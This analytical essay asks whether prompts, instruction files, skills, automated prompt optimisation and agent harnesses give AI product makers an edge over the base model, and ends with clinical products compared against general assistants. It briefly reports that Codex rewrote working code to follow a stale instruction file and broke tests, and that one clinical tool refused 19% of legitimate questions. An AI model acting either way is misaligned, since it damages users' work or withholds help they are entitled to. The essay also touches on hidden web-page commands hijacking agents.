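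Anthropic's guide recommends giving a model the smallest set of useful tokens that produces the result, because it treats attention as a limited resource. A model can relate every token to every other, so *n* tokens form *n*² pairs, and ten times as much text means a hundred times as many pairs. Models are also trained less on long texts than on short ones.

The guide recommends instructions that fall between rigid rules and vague guidance. A rule that flags any clause containing the word "merger" will miss a clause that only mentions selling shares. An instruction to flag risky clauses is too vague because it doesn't specify what this client considers risky. Anthropic suggests starting with a minimal prompt and the best available model, then adding instructions and a few varied examples to correct the failures that appear in testing.

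Anthropic describes three techniques for tasks that outgrow the context, two of which are compaction and note-taking. In compaction, the model summarises the conversation so far and continues from the summary. Claude Code keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, drops redundant tool output, and adds the five files it opened most recently. Compaction can lose a detail that matters only later. For example, a model reviewing hundreds of contracts might drop an exception in the twelfth that the three-hundredth refers to. In note-taking, the agent writes notes to a file outside the context and reads them again when it needs them. An agent that played Pokémon kept maps and running counts this way over thousands of steps.

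The third technique gives parts of the task to sub-agents, each of which starts with an empty context and returns a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Suppose forty sub-agents each read ten of the client's four hundred contracts. At 10,000 tokens per contract, each sub-agent reads 100,000 tokens. If each returns a 1,500-token summary, the main agent reads 60,000 tokens instead of 4 million, but it misses any clause that the summaries leave out.

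These techniques take skill to apply, but they are not rare. Anthropic's guide is public, and the company sells two of the functions it describes, clearing old tool results and storing notes, as features of its developer platform. Anthropic also expects better models to need less human curation.

### Tricks of phrasing

Much popular prompting advice is about wording, such as being polite to the model or telling it that it is a world-class expert. Researchers at the Wharton School have tested this advice in a series of reports. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 198 PhD-level science questions, asking each question 100 times per wording.

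GPT-4o's accuracy on one question differed by 61 percentage points depending on whether the prompt began "Please answer" or "I order you to answer". On another question, it differed by 63 points in the opposite direction. Across all the questions, the differences almost cancelled out. A product maker could not have exploited these differences, because it had no way to tell in advance which wording would suit which question.

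Telling the models how to format their answers had a more consistent effect. Removing that instruction lowered the share of questions GPT-4o answered correctly all 100 times by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o mini's share by 12.1. The share each model answered correctly more than half the time hardly changed, so the instruction mainly made the answers more consistent.

Both models are now old, but the later reports had similar findings. According to a summary in Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*, neither tips nor threats significantly improved results on difficult tests, and expert personas did not reliably improve accuracy. The persona test covered six models and used graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine. Personas may be more useful for other work. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended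 Task Execution* (2026) cites research in which they improved results on some kinds of task but worsened them when the model had to recall knowledge.

The best-known prompting phrase asks the model to think step by step. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared eight prompting techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. Eight models that were not using built-in reasoning scored 48.3% on average when asked directly. Five prompts that called for reasoning raised this by 3.9 to 4.7 points and did not differ significantly from one another. Asking the model to reason "as a reliability engineer" worked no better than the plain phrase.

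With built-in reasoning switched on, the same five prompts changed the accuracy of four models by no more than about half a point. Wharton's report on step-by-step prompts also found only marginal gains for reasoning models, which took 20–80% longer to answer when given these prompts. Switching on built-in reasoning can improve accuracy much more than any phrase in a prompt. It raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.7 points in Preet and colleagues' tests, and any rival can change the same setting.

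The measured value of step-by-step prompts also depends on what they are compared with. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested 36 models. With a step-by-step prompt, the most accurate model scored 2.7 points higher than when simply asked for an answer, and 16.0 points higher than when forced to answer immediately. Models now often reason in writing without being told to, so a product gets much of the benefit without such a prompt.

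Bad wording can still make a model perform worse. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that surface changes to prompts lowered the scores of all the models it tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Cheaper models may also need more help from the prompt. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) found that worked examples helped smaller models most in its coding tests, while GPT-4o gained little or did worse.

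### Instructions that carry facts

A prompt can give a model facts it could not have worked out, such as that a client keeps its signed leases in a separate folder, while an instruction to think carefully adds no new information. Programmers write such facts in instruction files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents read at the start of each session. More than 60,000 open-source projects have one.

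*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help, using four pairings of model and agent: Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, and an open-weight model in Qwen Code. The tests covered 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from less popular ones.

| Instruction file | Projects | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
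|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the agent's model | Popular | −0.5% | +20% |
| Written by the agent's model | Less popular | −2% | +23% |
| Written by the developers | Less popular | +2.4% | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant. The agents did follow the files, using a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But project overviews did not help them reach the relevant code sooner, probably because they could navigate the project by reading the code itself. Costs rose because the instructions led the agents to search and test more.

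Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found much the same with newer models in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 solved 53.3% without context files and 55.6% with them, and Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 58.8% without and 56.9% with. In one of the failures that came closest to passing, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but its code waited for a request to fail and then tried again. A fact about the project would not have prevented that mistake. The experiment is too small to rule out a useful gain, since it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a true effect of 30 points.

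One fact did save time, a warning in one project's file that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. In that project, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. Khatri found this only after the planned analysis, in one project and with one of the two agents. A file can remove steps by warning against waste or add them by asking for extra checks, which may help explain why *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) links these files to faster work and fewer tokens, while Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs.

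Written knowledge seems to add much more when the model lacks it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested skills, which are folders of expert instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference material, that an agent opens when it needs them. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness, skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, which models know better. In the same harness, the open-weight GLM 5.1 solved 58.4% of the tasks with skills, while GPT-5.5 solved 51.5% without them and 67.3% with them.

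The agents could not write this knowledge for themselves. When three of them wrote their own skills before starting, their success rates were 8 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. In some cases the agent never opened the files it had written, and in others the files contained errors stated as fact.

The average gain probably overstates what a product maker would see. Li, Liu and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference when they assembled the test. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) also objects that such tests supply the right skill for each task, whereas a real agent has to choose from its library.

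Facts in a prompt can also go out of date, and a model may still rely on them over better evidence. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol followed the outdated file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

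Xu and Wu attribute this to how the harness presents the text to the model, with the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a command hidden in a web page cannot take over an agent. Adding one sentence that told the agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The sentence worked because it settled which source to trust, and any competitor can add it.

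### Letting software write the prompt

A program can now do much of the prompt rewriting. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that improves a prompt by trial and error. One task uses questions whose answers require several Wikipedia articles. After a first search, the model has to write a second query. The starting prompt tells it only to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first results.

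GEPA repeats the following steps:

1. It runs a prompt on three training examples and records the model's output.
2. A scoring program grades each result and explains the grade, for example by listing the articles that the search missed.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the output and the explanations, and writes a revised prompt.
4. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same three examples. If the score improves, it adds the prompt to a pool and tests it on a larger validation set.
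5. It picks a prompt from the pool to revise next. When the budget runs out, it returns the one with the best average on the validation set.

In the fifth step, GEPA sometimes builds on a prompt with a lower average score that does best on a few difficult examples, because it may contain a useful rule. In a comparison on four tasks, this approach raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the prompt with the best average.

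The final prompt for the Wikipedia task contains rules that a person might have written after studying many failures. One rule is that if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question asks about the wider region, the query should name the region. GPT-4.1 mini's score rose from 38% to 69% on this task, and its average over six tasks rose from 53.0 to 65.2. The starting prompts were very basic, so a firm whose staff have already refined a prompt by hand should expect a smaller gain.

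Running GEPA on all six tasks cost $86, or about $14 each. GEPA needs no access to the model's parameters, so a company that rents a closed model can use it. On Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, it raised the average score by 9.6 points with about 3,900 trial runs per task. Retraining the model by reinforcement learning raised the average by 3.7 points with 24,000 runs per task.

### The tests behind the prompt

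GEPA can improve a prompt only for tasks where it can score the answers. For the Wikipedia task, Agrawal and colleagues used 150 training examples and 300 validation examples from a public dataset that already included the correct answers. The maker of a legal product would have to create its own examples. If a lawyer needs 40 minutes to choose a question, find the right clauses and write down what a good answer must contain, 450 examples would take 300 hours and cost $90,000 at $300 an hour. The computing might cost a few hundred dollars with a more expensive model, so nearly all the expense would be in the examples.

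The examples also contain decisions that competitors may not have made, such as whether the product should report a clause that lets the other party cancel only if the buyer is a competitor, or whether an answer that finds seven of eight clauses should fail or get most of the marks. A company that has settled hundreds of such questions with its customers has a usable definition of good work. Keeping the examples private stops rivals from tuning their prompts on them. It also stops model developers from training on them, which would raise the scores without improving the product for customers.

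If the score rewards the wrong thing, optimisation makes the product worse. Suppose the scoring program rewards each correct citation but doesn't penalise irrelevant ones. GEPA will favour prompts that produce long lists of citations, which give the lawyers more to read.

A maker that runs each test only once could also easily count an unreliable answer as a success. In Wharton's first report, GPT-4o answered about 47% of the questions correctly in more than half of its 100 attempts, but only about 30% correctly in all 100.

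Tests also catch faults that a person reading the prompt would miss. Agrawal and colleagues ran their method in reverse to find harmless-looking text that would make a model fail. They added remarks to a mathematics prompt, such as the fact that honey never spoils, and left the task and the answer format unchanged. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the answer placeholder instead of replacing it with a number.

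A test set remains useful after a supplier retires a model, because the product's maker can run GEPA again on the same examples to find a new prompt that suits the replacement. Real users' failed requests will be the hardest part of the test set for a rival to reproduce, as with the questions for testing retrieval.

### When a rival reads the prompt

A product maker should not count on keeping its prompt secret. Some companies publish their system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of the context), and other companies' prompts have leaked. Xu and Wu print the text that Claude Code places before a project's instruction file to tell the model that the file's instructions override its default behaviour.

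Codex and Claude Code each have their own prompt for writing instruction files, and Gloaguen and colleagues tried both prompts with all the agents in their experiment. Claude Code did better with files generated by the Codex prompt, while the two GPT models did better with those files on one set of tasks and worse on the other. Neither prompt was consistently better, so a company that copied its competitor's prompt would not have gained a reliable advantage.

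A prompt full of learned rules is more worth copying. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that GEPA had optimised for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 mini. The average score rose by 9.0 points, about three-quarters of the gain from optimising for GPT-4.1 mini itself. This is close to the best case for a copier, because the tasks and the search system stayed the same.

A rival that obtained the 3,900 tokens of standing text in the legal example would benefit less. It could use the rules, the examples and the output format the same day. The descriptions of tools it doesn't have would be useless, and it would still need access to each client's contracts. Some instructions might be harmful, such as one that corrects a fault the rival's model doesn't have. Without tests, the rival couldn't tell which lines to keep, and it would have the same problem again when it changed models.

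Expert knowledge in plain text is the most exposed to copying. The skills in *SkillsBench* are ordinary files that work with many models, so anyone who copies a good one can get much of its benefit. Li, Liu and colleagues counted about two million skills already public in community collections. A firm with a valuable private skill can limit the damage from a leak by storing the skill's rules in a database and sending only those that a request needs, but each rule can still leak when it enters the model's context.

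Rules about a single customer are less useful to a competitor who copies a prompt. Suppose a leaked prompt reveals that one law firm accepts weaker terms from its long-standing clients. A competitor could use that rule only to serve the same firm, and the firm could tell the competitor the rule anyway.

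## How much the model and the harness each contribute

The experiments on retrieval and prompts changed one part of a product at a time, but customers buy the whole harness. To measure what it adds, researchers run several models in several harnesses on the same tasks. If premise 2 is right, changing the harness but not the model should noticeably change the quality of the work.

### Two models in two harnesses

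Suppose models A and B each attempt 100 tasks in a plain harness and again in a better one. The table shows how many they solve.

| | Plain harness | Better harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 58 | 54 |
| Model B | 66 | 82 | 74 |
| Average | 58 | 70 | 64 |

Model B solves 20 more tasks than model A on average, so its average is 10 above the overall average of 64. The better harness adds 12 tasks on average, so its average is 6 above the overall average. If these two effects added up, model B in the better harness would solve 64 + 10 + 6 = 80 tasks, but it solves 82. The extra 2 tasks are the interaction, or pairing effect, which arises because the better harness adds 16 tasks for model B and only 8 for model A.

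Researchers usually report these effects as shares of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the overall average:

variance = 10² + 6² + 2² = 140

The model accounts for 71% of the variance (100 of the 140), the harness for 26% and the pairing for 3%. The harness adds more than half as many tasks as the better model does, but its share of the variance is only about a third of the model's, because squaring the effects exaggerates the gap between them.

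The shares also depend on which models are in the table. Model C solves 64 tasks in the plain harness and 80 in the better one. If it replaces model A, each model's average is 1 task from the overall average and each harness's average is 8 tasks from it. The harness then accounts for 98% of the variance, although the harnesses are the same.

### Bulut's analysis of two leaderboards

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, applied this kind of calculation to public results from SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark consists of 500 real problems that people reported in open-source Python projects, and an agent solves one if its changes to the code pass hidden tests. Bulut analysed 166 runs with the following formula:

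log-odds of solving a task = model + harness + pairing − difficulty of the task

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are zero when the two chances are equal. On this scale, an improvement from 98% to 99% is larger than one from 50% to 51%, because it halves the failures while the other hardly changes them.

Over all 166 runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the harness for 38% and their pairing for 9%. The 38% is hard to trust, because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness and 39 of the 65 harnesses ran only one model. If a start-up enters its own harness with a model that nobody else has entered and solves 70% of the tasks, the results cannot show how much each contributed. Because of this confounding, the split depends on the software's general assumptions about how much models and harnesses vary.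 In 34 of the runs, the team also did not disclose its model.

Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on a subset of the leaderboard in which every model ran in at least two harnesses and every harness ran at least two models. The model's share rose to 81%, while the harness accounted for 14% and the pairing for 5%. Only 35 runs qualified, with ten models and ten harnesses, so the plausible ranges are wide: 54–93% for the model, 2–39% for the harness and 2–14% for the pairing. In this subset, the pairing effect was statistically significant but the harness effect was not. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in an agent from the software company EPAM, but GPT-4o solved only 26% of the tasks in that agent, compared with 38–39% in two other harnesses.

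Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, allows a more precise estimate. More than half of the models were tested in several harnesses, and most runs included five attempts at each task. The model accounted for 88% of the variance in results (range 82–93%), the harness for 8% (4–14%), and the particular pairing of the two for 4% (2–6%).

Even with a share of 8%, the harness makes a useful difference. Bulut estimates that if an average model in an average harness has a 50% chance of solving a task, a harness one standard deviation better raises that chance to about 62%, while a model one standard deviation better raises it to about 82%.

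Bulut also tested how well the formula predicted the scores of runs left out of the calculation. On Terminal-Bench, the average error was 4.1 percentage points, compared with 4.9 from averaging the same model's other runs. On SWE-bench Verified, knowing the harness as well as the model did not reduce the error.

These results don't show what would happen if a company replaced its harness, because the teams chose which models to combine with which harnesses and submitted their own scores. The comparison also depends on the measure. When *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) used ranges instead of variances on the same leaderboard, the best and worst harness for a typical model were 15.6 points apart, while the best and worst model for a typical harness were 12.0 points apart. Repeat submissions of the same model and harness typically differed by 5.4 points. The gap between models may be small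 because teams try their harness with a few strong models and leave out the weak ones.

### Experiments that run every combination

In four experiments from 2026, researchers chose the models and harnesses themselves and ran every combination:

- Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks.
- Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each.
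- Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks, including 63 tasks from the harder Terminal-Bench 4.
- Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each.

| Experiment | Model | Harness | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
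| Dan and colleagues | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Wang and colleagues | 58% | 12% | 12% |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4, all five models | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| The same, two best models only | 42% | 13% | 46% |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 3% | 88% | 9% |

The figures for the medical tasks are as published, and the missing 18% is variation between repeated runs. The last three rows apply the invented table's method to the published scores, so their pairing figures also include some chance variation. Dan and colleagues measured variation in the outcome of each attempt. The task explained 32% of it, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%, and almost all the rest was chance. The table rescales the shares for model, harness and pairing to add up to 100%.

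### Which models the researchers compared

Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because they had similar scores on a coding leaderboard. The models' average scores across harnesses differed by less than 2 points, while the harnesses' average scores across models ranged from 53.2% to 63.2%. As with models B and C, the harness accounts for nearly all the variance because the models hardly differ. The paper limits its conclusion to long tasks and models of comparable ability.

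The two rows from Terminal-Bench 4 show the same thing within one experiment. DeepSeek V4 Pro never solved more than 6 of the 63 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra never solved fewer than 31. With models this different, the harness accounts for 2% of the variance. When only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are compared, the model's share falls by more than half, and the pairing of model and harness accounts for the largest share. The table shows how many tasks these two models solved.

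| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| The supplier's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 31 | 35 |

Claude Opus 5 is the better model in OpenHands and the much worse one in PI. These results come from single runs, so some of the smaller gaps may be chance, but Li, Zhou and colleagues found specific causes in the records. PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes can leave the model waiting until the task's deadline. In PI, GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on more than half of its commands. OpenHands ends a run when the model keeps repeating the same failed action. It ended 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 was resending an edit command with its content missing. Kimi K3 avoided this problem in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing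 files, and scored highest there on all three benchmarks.

A supplier's own harness was not always the best one for its model. Claude Code gave Claude Opus 5 its highest score on two of the three benchmarks, but Codex did not give GPT-6 Astra its highest score on any of them.

Other experiments give conflicting results on how much the harness affects a model's performance. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long tasks across several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1's scores in different harnesses were within a point of each other. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that the ranking of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 on AI research tasks was the same whether they ran in Claude Code, in their suppliers' own harnesses or in OpenCode, an open-source harness.

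### How poor the weaker harness is

The largest gaps come from comparisons in which one harness suits the task badly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran models on 50 programming tasks in both SWE-Agent, a harness built for programming, and a general-purpose harness. OpenAI's o4-mini, on its low reasoning setting, solved 54% of the tasks in SWE-Agent and 6% in the general-purpose harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues quote two more gaps from this leaderboard: Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34%, and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. A company selling to programmers would be unlikely to choose the general-purpose harness, so these gaps overstate the differences between serious competitors.

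The weakest harness in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' own experiment was deliberately minimal and did not retry failed commands or shorten the history as it grew. Excluding it reduces the average gap between the best and worst harness from 10 points to 5.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared three harnesses that programmers use: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. They ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, a typical repeat changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as switching harness, while switching model changed 26%. In a larger set of 445 tasks, they ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in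 mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, whose solve rate on the larger set was 8 to 9 percentage points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. This is probably because OpenCode does not resume a response that reaches the length limit, whereas Claude Code prompts the model to continue. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did 14 points better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. Dan and colleagues found a similar exception in Inkling, whose scores ranged from 84.1% to 91.6% across three harnesses. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored between 95.6% and 97.7% in all three, which left little room for improvement.

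A harness can also score poorly because researchers connected it poorly to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

### Differences that could be chance

A large gap between harnesses on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, proves little because the test was small. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in τ-bench's four harnesses, and each combination attempted 15 tasks once. Changing the harness moved one model's score by as much as 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a difference of four tasks. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last in another. The harness explained 2.9% of the variation in results and the model 0.8%, and none of the differences between harnesses was statistically significant.

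Liu and Han's repeated runs show that a single run could easily mislead a product maker. On its first run of the 445 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. On the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a gap that would have been statistically significant on its own by a standard test. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. With only 45 tasks, such a test would detect a true difference of 13 points about half the time.

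### What the task leaves to the harness

The medical experiment covered four kinds of work. The harness mattered most when models had to find facts in long patient histories, where it accounted for 25% of the variance, or 40% together with the pairing of model and harness. Few runs succeeded on work with clinical data files, such as screening patients for trials, and chance accounted for 40% of the variance there, slightly more than the model did.

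Wang and colleagues trace much of the difference to whether a run ends with an answer. They examined this for the patient histories and for clinical calculations, where the share of runs that produced an answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 percentage points. On questions that every harness had answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. A model may therefore do most of the work correctly and still fail because the harness stops too early or never collects the result.

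They also built a harness whose parts they could switch off one at a time. Qwen3.6 completed 44% of browser tasks, such as resolving a refused insurance claim, when the harness summarised older steps. Without the summaries it completed 5%, because in 67 of 72 runs the history outgrew the limit. Removing the summaries made almost no difference to clinical calculations, which are much shorter.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether models follow a bank's rules of conduct. Averaged over the models, the five harnesses scored between 87.3% and 92.1%. One Qwen model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the harness included a reviewer, but only 82.1% when the model had to search for the policy itself. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did about equally well in every harness.

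A harness can do so much of a task that the choice of model doesn't affect the result. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues studied a task in which an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service and removes the duplicates. The original harness used ordinary code to retry downloads, clean the records and submit them, and seven models produced identical files. When the models had to do these steps themselves, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%. A product maker with a task this regular can write the code once and rent the cheapest model, and its competitors can do the same.

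*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines which rankings would hold up if researchers repeated the tests under new conditions. It uses nine benchmarks from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and scores each ranking's stability, with 1 meaning perfectly stable. Rankings of complete agents, each combining a model and a harness, scored between 0.935 and 0.994 with new tasks. Rankings of models alone scored between 0.148 and 0.841, because the order of the models often depended on the harness. Adding more tasks would raise these lower scores by at most 0.10, so testing in more harnesses would usually help more. A leaderboard can therefore be a better guide for a customer buying a complete agent than for a product maker choosing a model to rent.

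Hardy and colleagues also concluded that a harness can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its total. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports an extreme case on CORE-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would each solve every task if given the best harness for it. But choosing the harness after seeing the results also counts lucky runs. In 12 cases where exactly one of two harnesses solved a task in each of two runs, Liu and Han found that the same harness succeeded both times in only 5, about what chance would produce.

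### Effects on cost

Harnesses that solve about the same number of tasks can cost very different amounts to run. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in PI and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, but GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every harness. In Liu and Han's experiment, GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success. For Claude Opus 5.5, however, the cost per attempt differed by less than 10% between harnesses.

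Part of the difference comes from the instructions and tool descriptions that a harness sends with every call. These take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model needed 141 steps there, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and each step resends a growing history.

GPT-6 Astra had the most striking cost gap between harnesses on Terminal-Bench 4. It solved 60% of the tasks in PI at $4.66 per attempt, or $7.73 per solved task, and 52% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94 per attempt, or $38.07 per solved task. If customers paid $50 for each solved task, a firm using PI would keep about $42 before other costs, and one using DeepSeek Harness about $12. A cheaper harness is therefore a competitive advantage even when the work is no better, but PI is publicly available, so a rival could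 adopt it. The saving also depends on the model, because Claude Opus 5 cost $20.28 per attempt in PI and solved half as many tasks as GPT-6 Astra.

### What the shares mean for competitors

If every competitor in the invented example rents model B, the one with the better harness solves 82 tasks and the others solve 66. The whole gap comes from the harness, even though the harness accounts for only 26% of the variance in the table. That 26% was calculated across different models, so it doesn't apply to competitors who all use the same one.

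Now suppose the company with the better harness can get only model A. It solves 58 tasks and loses to a rival that runs model B in the plain harness. The same happened with real models on Terminal-Bench 4, where Kimi K3 solved 18 tasks in its best harness and GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in its worst. When a competitor has a much better model, improving the harness may not be enough to catch up.

A good harness gives a company less advantage over others using the same model if their harnesses are also good. Claude Opus 5 solved between 19 and 36 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4 depending on the harness, so a poor choice could nearly halve a product's results. Claude Opus 5.5's results in three established harnesses differed by at most two tasks out of 45. Competent programming harnesses are public, so a competitor can probably avoid the worst results by downloading and testing several. It would have more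 trouble matching a harness built for unusual work, such as the long browser tasks in the medical experiment.

The pairing effect also makes it risky to change the model without changing the harness. A company using Claude Opus 5 in OpenHands would have solved 36 tasks. Switching to GPT-6 Astra in the same harness would have lowered that to 31, while also switching the harness to PI would have raised it to 38. Since new models overtake old ones within months, a company that can quickly test and adjust its harness may do better than one that has perfected its harness for a single model.

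These experiments cover only part of premise 2. The harnesses are mostly public, and within each experiment they work on the same task materials, so no product has data that its rivals lack. Exclusive access to a landlord's leases, for example, would not raise a product's score on SWE-bench Verified. But supplying the right source can matter more than most of these harness changes. In the clinical test, one abstract raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 60% to 92%. To measure the advantage from private data, an experiment would need to run the same model in the same harness with and without a company's private files, on questions from its real customers.

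## Specialist products against general assistants in medicine and law

A doctor who wants to check the treatment for a rare infection can ask OpenEvidence, a product built for physicians, or ChatGPT. Since late 2025, several research groups have compared the two options. Their comparisons don't hold the base model equal, which premise 2 requires, because the makers of the leading clinical products don't disclose which models they use. A specialist product may therefore lose because its sources add nothing or because it runs on an older model. The comparisons do test whether the finished product gives better answers than the general assistant its customers could use instead, which matters as much to a product maker.

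### General models win in *Nature Medicine*

In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025), Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues compared general models with OpenEvidence and its competitor UpToDate Expert AI, from the publisher Wolters Kluwer. They updated the general models and added a test with physicians before *Nature Medicine* published the study on 12 June 2026.

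The published version has three parts. The first, MedQA, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The second, HealthBench, which OpenAI created, scores answers to health questions against lists of criteria. The third uses 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, had typed into its private version of GPT. The table combines scores from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* and the journal's *Peer Review File*.

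| System | MedQA (500 questions) | HealthBench (500 items, out of 100) | Clinicians' own questions (100, scored 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

The general models did better in all three parts, but by very different margins. On MedQA, Claude Opus 4.6 answered three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 39 more. On the clinicians' questions, both specialist products did about as well as the free summary that Google shows above its search results.

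Twelve physicians scored the answers to those 100 questions without knowing which system had written them. Each answer received scores from three physicians for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Their scores for the same answer often differed, usually by one point, but all twelve gave the general models higher average scores than both clinical products.

OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, averaging 2.84. Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, while the general models and OpenEvidence refused 1–3%. The physicians found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or invented facts.

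### Objections from reviewers and vendors

The manuscript first submitted to the journal used only MedQA and HealthBench. One reviewer objected that both benchmarks are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training (contamination). The reviewer also noted that OpenAI had created HealthBench, an OpenAI model had graded the answers, and an OpenAI model was among the best performers.

Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding the clinicians' questions, which had never been public, and by replacing the single grader with a majority vote of three models. These were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three general models the study was testing. In the second round, the reviewer wrote that the physicians' scores should be the main evidence and HealthBench a supplement. That seems right, but the conclusion then rests largely on 100 questions and twelve physicians.

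The same reviewer thought the researchers had treated the products unequally. They sent questions to the general models through a programming interface (API), which let them control the settings. The clinical products offered no API, so the researchers typed every question into a website and may have received shorter or differently formatted answers. A later study of medical safety by Wu and colleagues, described below, gives this objection some support. Every product they tested both ways scored lower when they typed in the questions by hand, although they did the two tests in different months.

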